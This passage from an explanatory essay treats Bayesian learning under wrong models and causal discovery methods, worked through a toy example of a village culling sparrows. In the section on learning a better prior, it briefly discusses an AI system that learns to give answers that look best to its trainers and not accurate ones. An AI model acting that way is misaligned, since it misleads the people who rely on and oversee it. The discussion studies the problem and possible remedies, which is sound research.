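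Leike and Hutter chose these priors to cause problems, and their proof gives no reason to think ordinary priors are this bad. But an agent can be trapped by any fear strong enough to stop it from testing whether the fear is justified. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The village's agent would then skip the cull about once in every hundred draws, and one good harvest would end its fear. But skipping the cull would end all harvests if the fear were justified.

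### When every hypothesis is wrong

The other condition for convergence, that the truth has some prior probability, is harder to meet. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that without it, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that for a wide range of models the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount by which each observation raises the log-odds of the truth over the hypothesis. The figure of 0.5 for a two-flock trial is this divergence for the hypothesis b = 0 when the truth is b = 1.

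The closest hypothesis in this sense may recommend the wrong action. Suppose the agent considers only b = 0 and b = 3, gives them equal probability, and the truth is still b = 1. At first it spares the sparrows, because its average value for b is 1.5. Then it watches two-flock trials. The forecast is 62 tonnes under b = 0 and 50 under b = 3, and the true average is 58, so the divergences are 0.5 and 2. Each trial therefore raises the log odds on b = 0 by 1.5 on average. After five trials the odds on b = 0 are typically about 1,800 to 1, and the agent kills every sparrow, although it would have done better to keep sparing them.

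The resulting disaster makes the agent even surer that b = 0. The harvest falls to 40 tonnes. The agent had expected 80 tonnes under b = 0, but under b = 3 the toy equations predict minus 40, which is further from the actual harvest.

Sometimes the posterior fails to converge in any sense, as in an example Berk gives. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simpler example. A coin is fair, but an agent thinks it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds on 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, the agent believes in the 80% coin at odds of about a million to one. More than a third of such runs have a surplus of at least ten heads or ten tails. As the tosses continue, the agent keeps switching from near certainty in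 one wrong hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

An agent can also have the wrong kind of hypothesis. Suppose it assumes that tosses are independent and starts out treating every rate of heads as equally likely. If heads and tails strictly alternate, its forecast settles near one half, which is a fair summary even though it misses the pattern. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the forecast never settles. The agent's probability of heads rises to about two-thirds by the end of a long run of heads, just before an even longer run of tails, and falls to about one-third by the end of that run.

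Economists call the best-fitting parameter value in a wrong model the pseudo-true value, and they often act on it as if it were the truth. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian would do the same. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from flaws in the model. They find that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value under priors that treat the model's error as vanishingly small and much larger errors as extremely unlikely. A Bayesian with such a prior must keep assuming that the error is as small as possible, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong. If the prior gives any fixed probability, however small, to a broader range of errors, the posterior no longer concentrates on the pseudo-true value once the data contradict the model.

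Andrews and colleagues instead offer an interval that widens as the model fits worse. Suppose three methods, each with unlimited data, estimate b as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so they cannot all be right. With equal weights the pseudo-true value is 0.4, which would lead the agent to kill the sparrows. Treating the disagreement among the methods like random scatter gives a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. This includes values on both sides of one half, so the agent can see that it does not know enough to decide.

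The interval has the right coverage on average under priors in which the errors have no preferred direction, but it offers little protection against a mistake that the methods share. For example, three surveys of what sparrows eat in winter would all estimate b as zero, and the interval would shrink to that wrong value.

Owhadi and Scovel (2013) are more pessimistic in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*. They show that for any Bayesian model with finitely many parameters, and any amount of data, another model can be arbitrarily close to it by standard measures of distance and still lead to the opposite conclusion. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that most nearby models mislead, but it means that a nearly correct model doesn't by itself guarantee a correct conclusion.

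### Mixtures and calibration

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* presents Demski's case against mixtures of slightly wrong goals, much of which also applies to causal hypotheses. He grants that a mixture may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, but he expects it to fail in the same way under strong enough optimisation.

The errors of wrong hypotheses can cancel out. A mixture with two-thirds of its weight on b = 0 and one-third on b = 3 has an average b of 1, and forecasts the expected harvest correctly for every cull. But as trials come in, Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to b = 0, so the errors no longer cancel.

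Demski therefore treats calibration as a separate requirement. An agent is calibrated, in his sense, if nobody can improve its estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. The agent that chose between b = 0 and b = 3 fails this test, because it forecasts 80 tonnes every year and gets 40, so anyone who looked at the records could improve its forecasts by subtracting 40. Bayes' rule doesn't make this correction, because neither hypothesis allows for it. A Bayesian agent is sure to become calibrated only if its prior includes the truth. Demski points out that other methods can be calibrated without being Bayesian. But these methods are guaranteed to become calibrated only eventually, which is little help with extreme actions that the agent has rarely or never tried.

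He also doesn't think a broad prior that gives every plausible hypothesis a reasonable weight is enough. In the worst case, a true hypothesis with a weight below one half may have no influence on the decision, because the optimiser can accept a terrible outcome under that hypothesis in exchange for gains under the others. For example, the grain agent kills every sparrow even though it gives b = 1 a probability of 40%.

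Demski was criticising Stuart Armstrong's proposal for handling uncertainty about goals. In reply, Armstrong agreed that the truth has to be among the hypotheses, but said he could ensure this by defining the correct goal as the output of a specified procedure. He also argued that designers need not foresee every future problem, as long as the system would recognise one when it arrived. Finally, he said a hypothesis does not need a weight above one half to matter, because even a small weight will protect something whose loss would be disastrous under that hypothesis.

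Armstrong's first reply doesn't apply to causal models, because a designer can define what an AI system should aim for but not how many insects a sparrow eats. The last reply applies well. Suppose a harvest as low as 40 tonnes causes a famine, and the agent counts the famine as losing another 1,000 tonnes. It then spares the sparrows whenever it gives b = 1 a probability above about 2%. Starting from 1%, it would need about two trials instead of ten before it spared them. Recognising how bad the worst case is makes up for most of the fault in the prior, but it wouldn't help if the prior were zero.

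Demski accepted that extra assumptions of this kind could help. He still preferred to design for the case where no hypothesis is true, partly because he doubted that people have an exact goal that any hypothesis could match.

### Learning a better prior

Neural networks have a prior too, because their design and training make them more likely to learn some patterns than others that fit the data equally well. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this prior is wrong and that this is a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out his reasoning. People will want AI systems to answer questions whose answers nobody can check. A system could learn to give the most accurate answer or the answer that looks best to the people training it. These two policies may give the same answers to questions that people can check reliably. If the second is simpler, training may favour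 it, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

Christiano's proposal is to replace the network's prior with a human one. Let Z be a body of background knowledge that people can read, such as a set of assumptions and rules of thumb. Given past questions x with known answers y, the method looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

People judge how plausible Z is, which gives the first term, and how likely each answer would be if Z were true, which gives the second. Other models learn to imitate both judgements. People then use the best Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from their answers to answer the rest. The sample comes from the same source as the rest, so the network never has to generalize to an unfamiliar kind of question.

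Suppose the past data are harvest records from years with 20 flocks, and the new questions are about culls. The statements "sparrows control insects" and "sparrows do not affect insects" fit those records equally well, so the second term is the same for both and the choice between them depends on human judgement. The method would choose correctly if the judge were Zhu Xi, a biologist who warned against the campaign against sparrows, but it would reproduce the planners' mistake if the judge were one of them.

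Z may also have to contain nearly everything an ordinary network would learn in order to compete with one, and Christiano later came to think that it would have to resemble the network's own internal structure. Beth Barnes, another researcher, thought the direction was right but said that the only versions she knew of that seemed likely to work were completely impractical.

### Updating more slowly

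A more modest repair leaves the hypotheses alone and changes how fast the agent learns. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of their paper, raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. Values in between make it learn more slowly.

They tested the idea on a problem where ordinary Bayesian learning should do well. The outcome depended on four variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise. The learner could choose among models that used up to 50 variables, or up to 100 in a second version. One of these models used exactly the right four variables and could represent their coefficients. The only mistake was that every model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, when about half the data points were "easy", with every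 variable at zero and no noise.

The easy points lie exactly where the best model predicts, yet they made the ordinary Bayesian learner much less accurate. Averaged over 30 runs with 50 variables, its squared error was about three times that of the best model until it had seen around 100 data points. It put most of its belief in models with far too many variables. With 100 variables, it took even longer to recover. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the learner did very well, and extra variables did no harm.

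This happens because the overcomplicated models all predict roughly zero at the easy points but disagree elsewhere. Averaging them gives a forecast that is confident at the easy points and vague everywhere else, which matches the uneven noise better than any single model could. Bayes' rule therefore gives the overcomplicated models more weight, even though they predict the outcome poorly.

Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tests several values of η by going through the data in order. For each value, it measures how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior predicts the next data point, and it keeps the value with the lowest total error. Because it scores single hypotheses, a value of η gets no credit for an average that predicts well when the hypotheses in it predict badly. In a version of the problem with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and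 predicted well. It did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong. When the model was right, it was only slightly worse, and sometimes better.

They did not prove that ordinary Bayes would fail forever, and they describe their data as "evilly chosen". But they cite later work in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on several real data sets.

When the hypotheses are sound, slower learning delays the right conclusion. With η = 0.4, the grain agent that starts at 1% needs about 23 trials instead of ten. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that slower learning also cannot repair some errors. SafeBayes looks for the closest available hypothesis, so an agent that considers only b = 0 and b = 3 will still arrive at b = 0, a few trials later, and kill the sparrows.

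### Competing with the best hypothesis

Prediction with expert advice gives up on finding the truth. It treats each hypothesis as an expert and aims to do nearly as well as whichever expert turns out best. Suppose expert i has prior weight wᵢ and gave the data that actually arrived a probability pᵢ. The weighted mixture gave those data a probability of at least wᵢpᵢ. Taking logarithms,

−log P(mixture) ≤ −log pᵢ + log(1/wᵢ).

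The left side is the mixture's total logarithmic loss, and the right side is the expert's loss plus a constant. For an expert with a weight of one in a million, the constant is 13.8, however much data arrives. The inequality holds for any data, even if no expert is right. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a related bound by the statistician Andrew Barron, which also holds when the model is completely wrong.

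A good logarithmic score may not be what the agent needs. In the regression experiment the ordinary Bayesian learner scored well on this measure while its squared error was three times too high. Vladimir Vovk proposed a more general rule in 1990, which weights each expert by

wᵢ × exp(−η × total loss so far),

where the loss can be anything the agent cares about. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound says that with a suitable η, the agent's expected total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most √(T ln N / 2). With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, that is about 34, or 0.034 per round.

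The choice of loss greatly affects whether the sparrows survive. If the experts are b = 0 and b = 3, and the loss measures forecasting error, b = 0 wins and the village kills the sparrows. Suppose instead that one expert always advises killing the sparrows, the other always advises sparing them, and the loss is the amount of grain the village would have lost by following each. Two separate valleys follow one adviser each, every year. The valley that kills its sparrows harvests an average of 40 tonnes, and the valley that spares them harvests an average of 60. Let η be 0.1 per tonne, and let the adviser who would spare the sparrows start with a weight of 1%. After three seasons that weight is about 80%, even if neither adviser knows anything about insects.

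The agent has to see the results of both policies, so one valley loses its sparrows. It also has to see them in time. If the insects take three years to multiply, the valley without sparrows harvests 80 tonnes in each of the first three seasons, and the weight the agent puts on sparing them falls to about 0.002%. The agent would then need about six bad harvests to change its mind.

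## Learning causal structure from observation

The agent would do better to learn what effect sparrows have without killing any. It could collect records from many farming districts, which already differ in their numbers of sparrows and insects, and look for patterns. Statisticians call this causal discovery from observational data. It can rule out many causal models, but it often leaves several that imply opposite actions.

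### Two graphs for the same records

Suppose the number of flocks, S, varies between districts around a mean of 20, with a variance of 4. The number of insects, I, follows the true equation, I = 10 + (20 − S), plus independent noise that also has a variance of 4. The harvest is 100 − S − 2I, plus the effect of the weather. All the variation is normally distributed.

A little natural variation in the number of flocks is enough for these records to contradict the agent's belief that b = 0. The agent's graph has no link between sparrows and insects, which implies that they are uncorrelated, but their correlation is about −0.71.

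The direction of the missing arrow is harder to find. When the agent regresses grain on sparrows alone, each extra flock is associated with one more tonne of grain, but when it also includes insects, each extra flock is associated with one tonne less. If sparrows reduce insects, the first estimate is the causal effect, because insects are a mediator and holding them fixed leaves out the grain that sparrows save by reducing them. But insects may instead reduce sparrows, because birds leave fields that insects have stripped. Insects are then a confounder, the second estimate is the causal effect, and killing every sparrow would add 20 tonnes of grain.

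The second story can reproduce the records exactly if insects vary around 10 with a variance of 8, S = 20 − ½(I − 10) plus noise with a variance of 2, and the harvest equation is unchanged. Sparrows still have a variance of 4, and their covariance with insects is still −4. Normal distributions with the same means, variances and covariances are identical, so more records could not distinguish the two models. But for do(S = 0), the first model predicts a harvest of 40 tonnes and the second predicts 80, so an agent that repaired its graph by adding an arrow from insects to sparrows would fit the data perfectly and still kill every sparrow.

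### What the methods assume

Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, the other variables that it does not affect give no further information about it. A causal graph can therefore factorise a joint distribution, and its missing arrows imply independences that an analyst can look for in the data.

Faithfulness is the reverse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. It fails in the grain example when b = ½, because the harm and good that sparrows do cancel out, leaving sparrows and grain uncorrelated. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) gives a more worrying case, in which smoking has an effect of 0.72 on a disease, and a hidden factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers the disease by 0.8. Since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, smoking and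 the disease are uncorrelated, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would conclude that smoking is harmless.

The usual defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows vary continuously. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians often make a similar assumption without noticing, for example when they drop a variable because its regression coefficient is small.

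Many methods also assume causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.

Even with perfect data and all three assumptions, independences cannot distinguish the true graph from others that imply the same independences, which are called Markov equivalent. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard test, which is that equivalent graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Suppose warm winters also increase insects but have nothing to do with sparrows. Sparrows and winter temperature are then independent overall. Among districts with the same number of insects, however, they are correlated, because a district with few sparrows and only an average number of insects probably had a cold winter.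 No other arrangement of arrows along those two links produces this pattern.

The original grain graph links all three variables and has no v-structure. Its links can be directed in six ways without making a loop, and all six are equivalent. Knowing that the harvest comes last leaves two graphs, one for each story about sparrows and insects.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Almost every causal model has an alternative that matches it on every possible observation but predicts a different result for some action. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved this, according to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the stronger claim that, without assumptions, the observed distribution never determines the results of all interventions.

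Even infinite observational data can leave a large amount of causal information missing. For one family of models, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that the missing information, measured in bits, grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the variables roughly quadruples it.

The theorem does not rule out identifying particular effects, and it applies only to an agent that assumes nothing about the graph. Discovery methods differ mainly in their assumptions.

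### Searching with independence tests

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, looks for independences between variables and infers the causal arrows from them. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) sets out its steps. Here is how it would run on the grain example, with winter temperature W added as a fourth variable that directly affects only insects.

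1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. Sparrows and winter temperature are, so the link S–W goes.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two. Winter temperature and grain become independent once sparrows and insects are both fixed, so the link W–G goes.
4. Look for two unlinked variables with a shared neighbour. S and W are both linked to I, and the algorithm separated them without holding I fixed. The arrows must therefore meet there: S → I ← W.
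5. Direct whatever else follows. W and G also share the neighbour I, but separating them did require holding I fixed, so the arrows do not meet at I and the remaining one must be I → G. The last link must be S → G, because the opposite arrow would complete a loop.

The algorithm needed only weather records, not a cull, to recover the whole graph, so the agent spares the sparrows. If insects controlled sparrows instead, warm winters would be correlated with fewer sparrows, and the correlation would disappear only when the agent held insects fixed.

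But the conclusion depends on causal sufficiency. Suppose wooded districts have more sparrows and fewer insects, but sparrows have no effect on insects. If nobody recorded the woods, the same independences appear in the data, and PC still draws an arrow from sparrows to insects. That arrow is now wrong, and the agent loses 20 tonnes by sparing the birds.

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) allows for hidden common causes. It searches more widely for sets of variables that separate a pair, because with hidden causes this can require holding fixed a variable that is a neighbour of neither. It also marks each end of a link separately. An arrowhead means that the variable at that end does not cause the other, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that it could be either. On the grain data, FCI would put an arrowhead at insects and a circle at sparrows. The agent would learn that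 insects do not control sparrows, but not whether sparrows control insects, so it still could not decide about the cull.

### Scoring whole graphs

Greedy equivalence search (GES) scores each graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. It starts with no links and keeps adding the one that improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes links as long as that improves the score. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, 2004) studies scores that, with enough data, favour the simplest structure that can represent the true distribution exactly.

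A common score is the log-likelihood minus ½ ln n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. With records from 1,000 districts, adding the missing link between sparrows and insects raises the log-likelihood by about 347 and the penalty by about 3.5, so GES would add it. Reversing the link changes neither number. Chickering and colleagues give the general rule that reversing an arrow produces an equivalent graph exactly when the two variables have the same parents, apart from the arrow itself. Sparrows and insects have no other parents in the three-variable graph. Adding winter temperature gives insects a parent that sparrows lack, which breaks the tie, as it did for PC.

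### Using the shape of the noise

Some methods can tell equivalent graphs apart by using more than the independences in the data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) reviews the conditions under which this is possible. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), for example, recovers the full graph if effects are linear, there are no hidden common causes and the noise is not normally distributed.

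To see why the shape of the noise helps, suppose each district has either 18 or 22 flocks, with equal probability, and the noise in insects is either −2 or +2. A district with 18 flocks then has 10 or 14 units of insects, and one with 22 has 6 or 10. The variances and covariances are the same as before, so the best straight lines are too. Predicting insects from sparrows leaves an error of ±2, whatever the number of sparrows. Predicting sparrows from insects leaves no error at 6 or 14 units of insects, but an error of two flocks at 10. Errors that depend on the supposed cause are a sign that the arrow points the wrong way, so LiNGAM would choose S → I. With normal noise, the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions, so they don't help identify the cause.

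Additive noise models also use the independence of noise to identify causal direction, but for nonlinear effects. If an outcome is a nonlinear function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, a model of the cause as a function of the outcome generally cannot have independent noise, even when the original noise is normally distributed.

An agent can also work out the causal direction if it knows that the noise terms have equal variance. In the original grain model, the noise terms for sparrows and insects both have a variance of 4, whereas in the reversed model the variances are 8 and 2, so the agent could rule out the reversed model. The variances must be equal in the units the agent uses, because measuring insects on a different scale changes the variance of their noise term.

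### NOTEARS and the order of variances

PC and GES decide about links one at a time. NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, puts the strengths of all possible arrows into a matrix W and adjusts them together to minimise the squared error

(1/n) ‖X − XW‖²,

where X holds the data. A smooth function of W, which is zero only if the arrows form no loop, keeps the graph acyclic. This turns a search over separate graphs into a problem for ordinary numerical optimisation.

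NOTEARS did remarkably well on simulated data, and Reisach and colleagues found out why. For two variables, the squared error of the model X → Y is the variance of X plus the variance of Y that X leaves unexplained. In the grain example this is 4 + 4 = 8 for S → I and 8 + 2 = 10 for I → S, so the method selects the correct arrow. If we count insects in units ten times as large, their variance falls to 0.08 and the errors become 4.04 and 2.08. The method then selects I → S, and as a result the agent kills every sparrow.

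Simulations rarely expose this weakness, because each variable in a typical simulated system takes on variance from its causes and adds some of its own. Reisach and colleagues found that, on average, more than 94% of the causal paths in their simulated graphs ran from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. They then wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it, and it matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. In real data on protein signalling, 57% of paths ran from lower to higher variance, close to the 50% expected by chance.

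Some clues of this kind remain after rescaling. In simulated chains of causes, correlations between neighbours tend to grow along the chain, so a simple rule can still identify the chain's direction more often than not. A method can therefore score well on simulations by learning patterns that come from the simulator.

### Is the search too hard for a computer?

Manheim's case for pessimism rested partly on the computing time needed to learn causal structure. The best-known support is the proof by Chickering and colleagues that learning Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method would also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which nobody expects such a method. The proof concerns finding the network with the fewest parameters that exactly represents a given distribution, and it holds even if each variable has at most three parents and the learner can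 ask an oracle whether any two variables are independent.

Chickering and colleagues start their proof from a problem known to be hard, which is finding the fewest arrows whose removal breaks every loop in a network. They replace each arrow with a small group of variables, one of them hidden. A Bayesian network over the measured variables cannot represent the hidden one faithfully, so it must use one of two arrangements for each group. Choosing the combination with the fewest parameters without creating a loop is equivalent to solving the original problem.

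Claassen and colleagues point out that a causal model can instead represent the link as the result of a hidden common cause. This takes fewer parameters than either arrangement and never creates a loop, so the puzzle disappears. They also show that a modified FCI can find everything that independences reveal about a graph of N variables, each with at most k neighbours, in at most about N^(2(k+2)) tests. PC, which assumes no hidden causes, needs about N^(k+2).

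For 100 variables with up to three neighbours each, these worst cases are 10²⁰ and 10¹⁰ tests, so a problem that is not NP-hard can still take a lot of computation. For graphs without a limit on neighbours, current methods often need exponentially many tests, according to *Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests* (2024). Computing time is a weak reason to think that sparse causal structure can't be learned, and test errors are a better one. All these results assume an oracle that never makes a mistake about independence, but real tests on limited data make many.

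### How much data is enough

Near-cancellation is common, even though exact cancellation may have probability zero. Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs of ten variables, each with about two neighbours, and drew arrow strengths uniformly between −1 and 1. They then measured how often a graph had at least one partial correlation (the correlation between two variables with others held fixed) that should differ from zero but was nearly zero. Almost every graph had one within 0.1 of zero, about 90% had one within 0.01, and about 70% had one within 0.001. The sampling error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n for n observations, so telling 0.01 from zero takes tens of thousands of observations, and telling 0.001 from zero takes millions.

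PC does not rely on all of these correlations, but leaving out the ones it doesn't need lowered the proportions only slightly. Stronger arrows help a good deal in tree-shaped graphs but make little difference in dense graphs, where many paths connect the same two variables and can offset each other.

Suppose b is 0.52 and the weather moves harvests by a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. The correlation between sparrows and grain is then only 0.014, and the agent would need records from roughly 20,000 districts to have an even chance of detecting it. With 1,000 districts and no weather variable, PC would probably remove the link between sparrows and grain. Because it removed the link without holding insects fixed, it would then orient the arrows from both sparrows and grain toward insects, which would mean that the harvest controls the insects. This error hardly affects the decision about sparrows,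 because at b = 0.52 a full cull reduces the harvest by only 0.8 tonnes. But the agent would also conclude that spraying insects cannot save any grain, when each unit killed would save two tonnes. Uhler and colleagues note that this kind of error does not arise if the analyst knows the order of the variables in time, because the analyst then only needs to estimate the strength of each arrow.

Robins and colleagues prove a more general limit. If there may be hidden common causes or the variables' order in time is unknown, then for any amount of data there are two models with different causal effects that the agent could not reliably tell apart. For any one faithful model, the chance of a wrong conclusion still goes to zero as the data grow, so the agent can know that it will eventually be right, but it can never know whether it has enough data yet.

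A stronger assumption can restore the guarantee. Spirtes and Zhang propose one that rules out certain near-cancellations in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2014). The drawback, according to Uhler and colleagues, is that the method sometimes has to return "undecidable".

### Results on systems with known answers

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tests 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these systems, 1,000 have randomly generated graphs and equations, 100 imitate operations such as hospital care or water supply, and 100 use scientific formulas. Seven of the methods are pretrained, meaning that a neural network learns from a large collection of systems with known graphs before it proposes a graph for each new dataset.

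The table gives F1 scores from observational data, with 1,000 records per system. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds. GIES is a version of GES that can also use experimental data. The control puts the variables in random order and regresses each on the ones before it.

| Method | Random systems | Operations | Scientific formulas |
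|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Several well-known methods barely beat random order, and some do worse. The scoring may understate PC's performance, because PC leaves some links undirected by design. LiNGAM's average is poor partly because its assumptions rarely hold, and it does relatively well on the systems with linear effects. The operational systems have 25 to 67 arrows, and even the graphs from FoundCause, the best method, need an average of about 27 additions, deletions or reversals to become correct.

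More data of the same kind would not fix this. On systems with 30 variables, FoundCause improved from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but reached only 0.66 with 10,000. LiNGAM and NOTEARS hardly changed, and two pretrained models got worse between 1,000 and 10,000 records. FoundCause also did worse on larger systems, falling from 0.67 with 10 variables to 0.56 with 100.

Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained model may do well because the test systems resemble the ones it learned from. The pretrained models' lead was only slightly smaller on unfamiliar kinds of system than on familiar ones. The ranking changed much more on real data. FoundCause's observational score dropped to 0.21 across 13 datasets, which included protein signalling in cells, a software system under different loads, and a wind tunnel and a light tunnel built for testing causal methods. Another pretrained model,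 CDFM, had the best score, 0.39. Some of this gap may come from errors in the "true" graphs, because experts drew up many of them and nobody has independently confirmed them.

Seven of the real datasets also include records of experiments, which seven methods could use. Adding these records improved the scores of four methods, left two about the same and made one worse.

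## Learning causal structure by experiment

The agent's records fit two explanations equally well: sparrows reduce insects, or insects drive away sparrows. The agent can decide between them with a small experiment. It takes 100 districts with 20 flocks each, tosses a coin for each district, and removes two flocks wherever the coin lands heads. The districts that keep all their flocks will harvest an average of 60 tonnes. The culled districts will average 62 tonnes if insects drive away sparrows, but 58 if sparrows reduce insects.

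### Why the coin matters

If officials chose where to cull, they might pick wooded districts, where sparrows are easy to find, and the woods might affect the harvest too. A coin toss that decides where to cull has no causes in common with the harvest. Randomising a variable deletes every arrow into it in the causal graph, so no confounder can link it to the outcome.

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, an economist and a philosopher, set out the arithmetic. In their notation, the harvest in district i is

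Yᵢ = βᵢTᵢ + (the sum of all other causes),

where Tᵢ is 1 if the agent culls there and 0 if not, and βᵢ is the effect of the cull in that district. The difference between the two groups' average harvests is the average effect plus any imbalance in the other causes. Randomising does not remove that imbalance from any one trial, since the coin may happen to put the rainier districts in one group. It makes the imbalance average zero over many imagined repetitions, and it lets the agent calculate how large the imbalance is likely to be.

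If weather makes district harvests vary with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes, a trial with 50 districts in each group estimates the cull's effect with a standard error of 0.8 tonnes. The agent, which believes b = 0, predicts that the cull will gain 2 tonnes per district. It will typically see a loss of about 2 tonnes, which is five standard errors from its prediction. The trial reduces the total harvest by 100 tonnes, as much as killing every sparrow in five districts would.

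The agent learns the total effect of the cull, which combines the grain that sparrows no longer eat with the grain that insects now destroy, even if nobody thought of insects beforehand.

Randomising also solves a problem that remains when an analyst has measured every confounder. Suppose rainfall affects both where officials cull and how much grain grows. No two districts have identical rainfall, so the analyst has to guess how the harvest and the chance of a cull vary with it. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) shows that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate, however large the sample. In a trial, the experimenter knows each district's chance of a cull and can weight the results accordingly. If wet districts had a one in ten chance, each culled wet district counts ten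 times. The average is then correct in expectation, even if the effect of rainfall is complicated.

In their hardest simulation, the treatment had no effect, but the chances of treatment and of a good outcome both jumped between 10% and 90% from one narrow band of the background variable to the next. Methods that ignored the true probabilities of treatment did much worse than methods that used them.

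An experimenter can also use a model of the outcome to make the estimate more precise. Aronow and colleagues show that, with suitable methods, the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is wrong. The grain agent could forecast each district's harvest from its rainfall and soil, then compare the forecast errors in culled and unculled districts. A bad forecast is equally bad in both groups on average, so its errors cancel in the comparison. This contradicts the premise that every correction that uses a wrong model must share the model's faults.

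### How many experiments a graph needs

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim objects that randomised trials would have to cover "the full factorial set of cases", meaning every combination of settings. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. Measuring the total effect of a cull requires only two settings, cull and no cull. Learning a whole causal graph requires more, but usually far fewer than 1,024.

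*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments are needed by considering pairs of variables. If an experiment randomises only one variable of a pair, it shows whether that variable directly causes the other. If it randomises neither, it shows whether they have a direct link but may not show its direction. If it randomises both, it reveals nothing about the link between them. An experimenter can determine the direct link between any two variables by randomising each in turn, or by randomising one in one experiment and neither in another.

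If each experiment randomises one variable, learning the causal graph of N variables takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case. The grain graph has three variables and takes two. When the agent randomises sparrows, the number of insects changes, and grain still varies with sparrows among districts that have the same number of insects, so sparrows directly affect both. When the agent randomises insects, grain changes, so insects affect grain.

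When an experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, learning the causal structure of N variables takes log₂ N + 1 experiments in the worst case, with the logarithm rounded down. Ten variables therefore need four experiments instead of nine. One design gives each variable a different four-digit binary code, excluding 1111. Each experiment corresponds to one digit and randomises the variables that have a 1 in that place. Because any two codes differ in at least one place, at least one experiment randomises exactly one variable of each pair. Excluding 1111 ensures that each pair also gets a second useful test.

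Limiting how many variables an experiment can randomise at once raises the number of experiments needed. For 16 variables, the worst case is five experiments with no limit, seven with a limit of four variables, and 15 with a limit of one.

These results assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no selective sampling. They also assume that the experimenter always identifies correctly which variables are independent, so each "experiment" may need very many districts. Manheim is partly right about combinations, since randomising five variables independently produces up to 32 of them, but the experimenter doesn't need to test all 1,024 combinations of the ten variables.

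### When combinations matter

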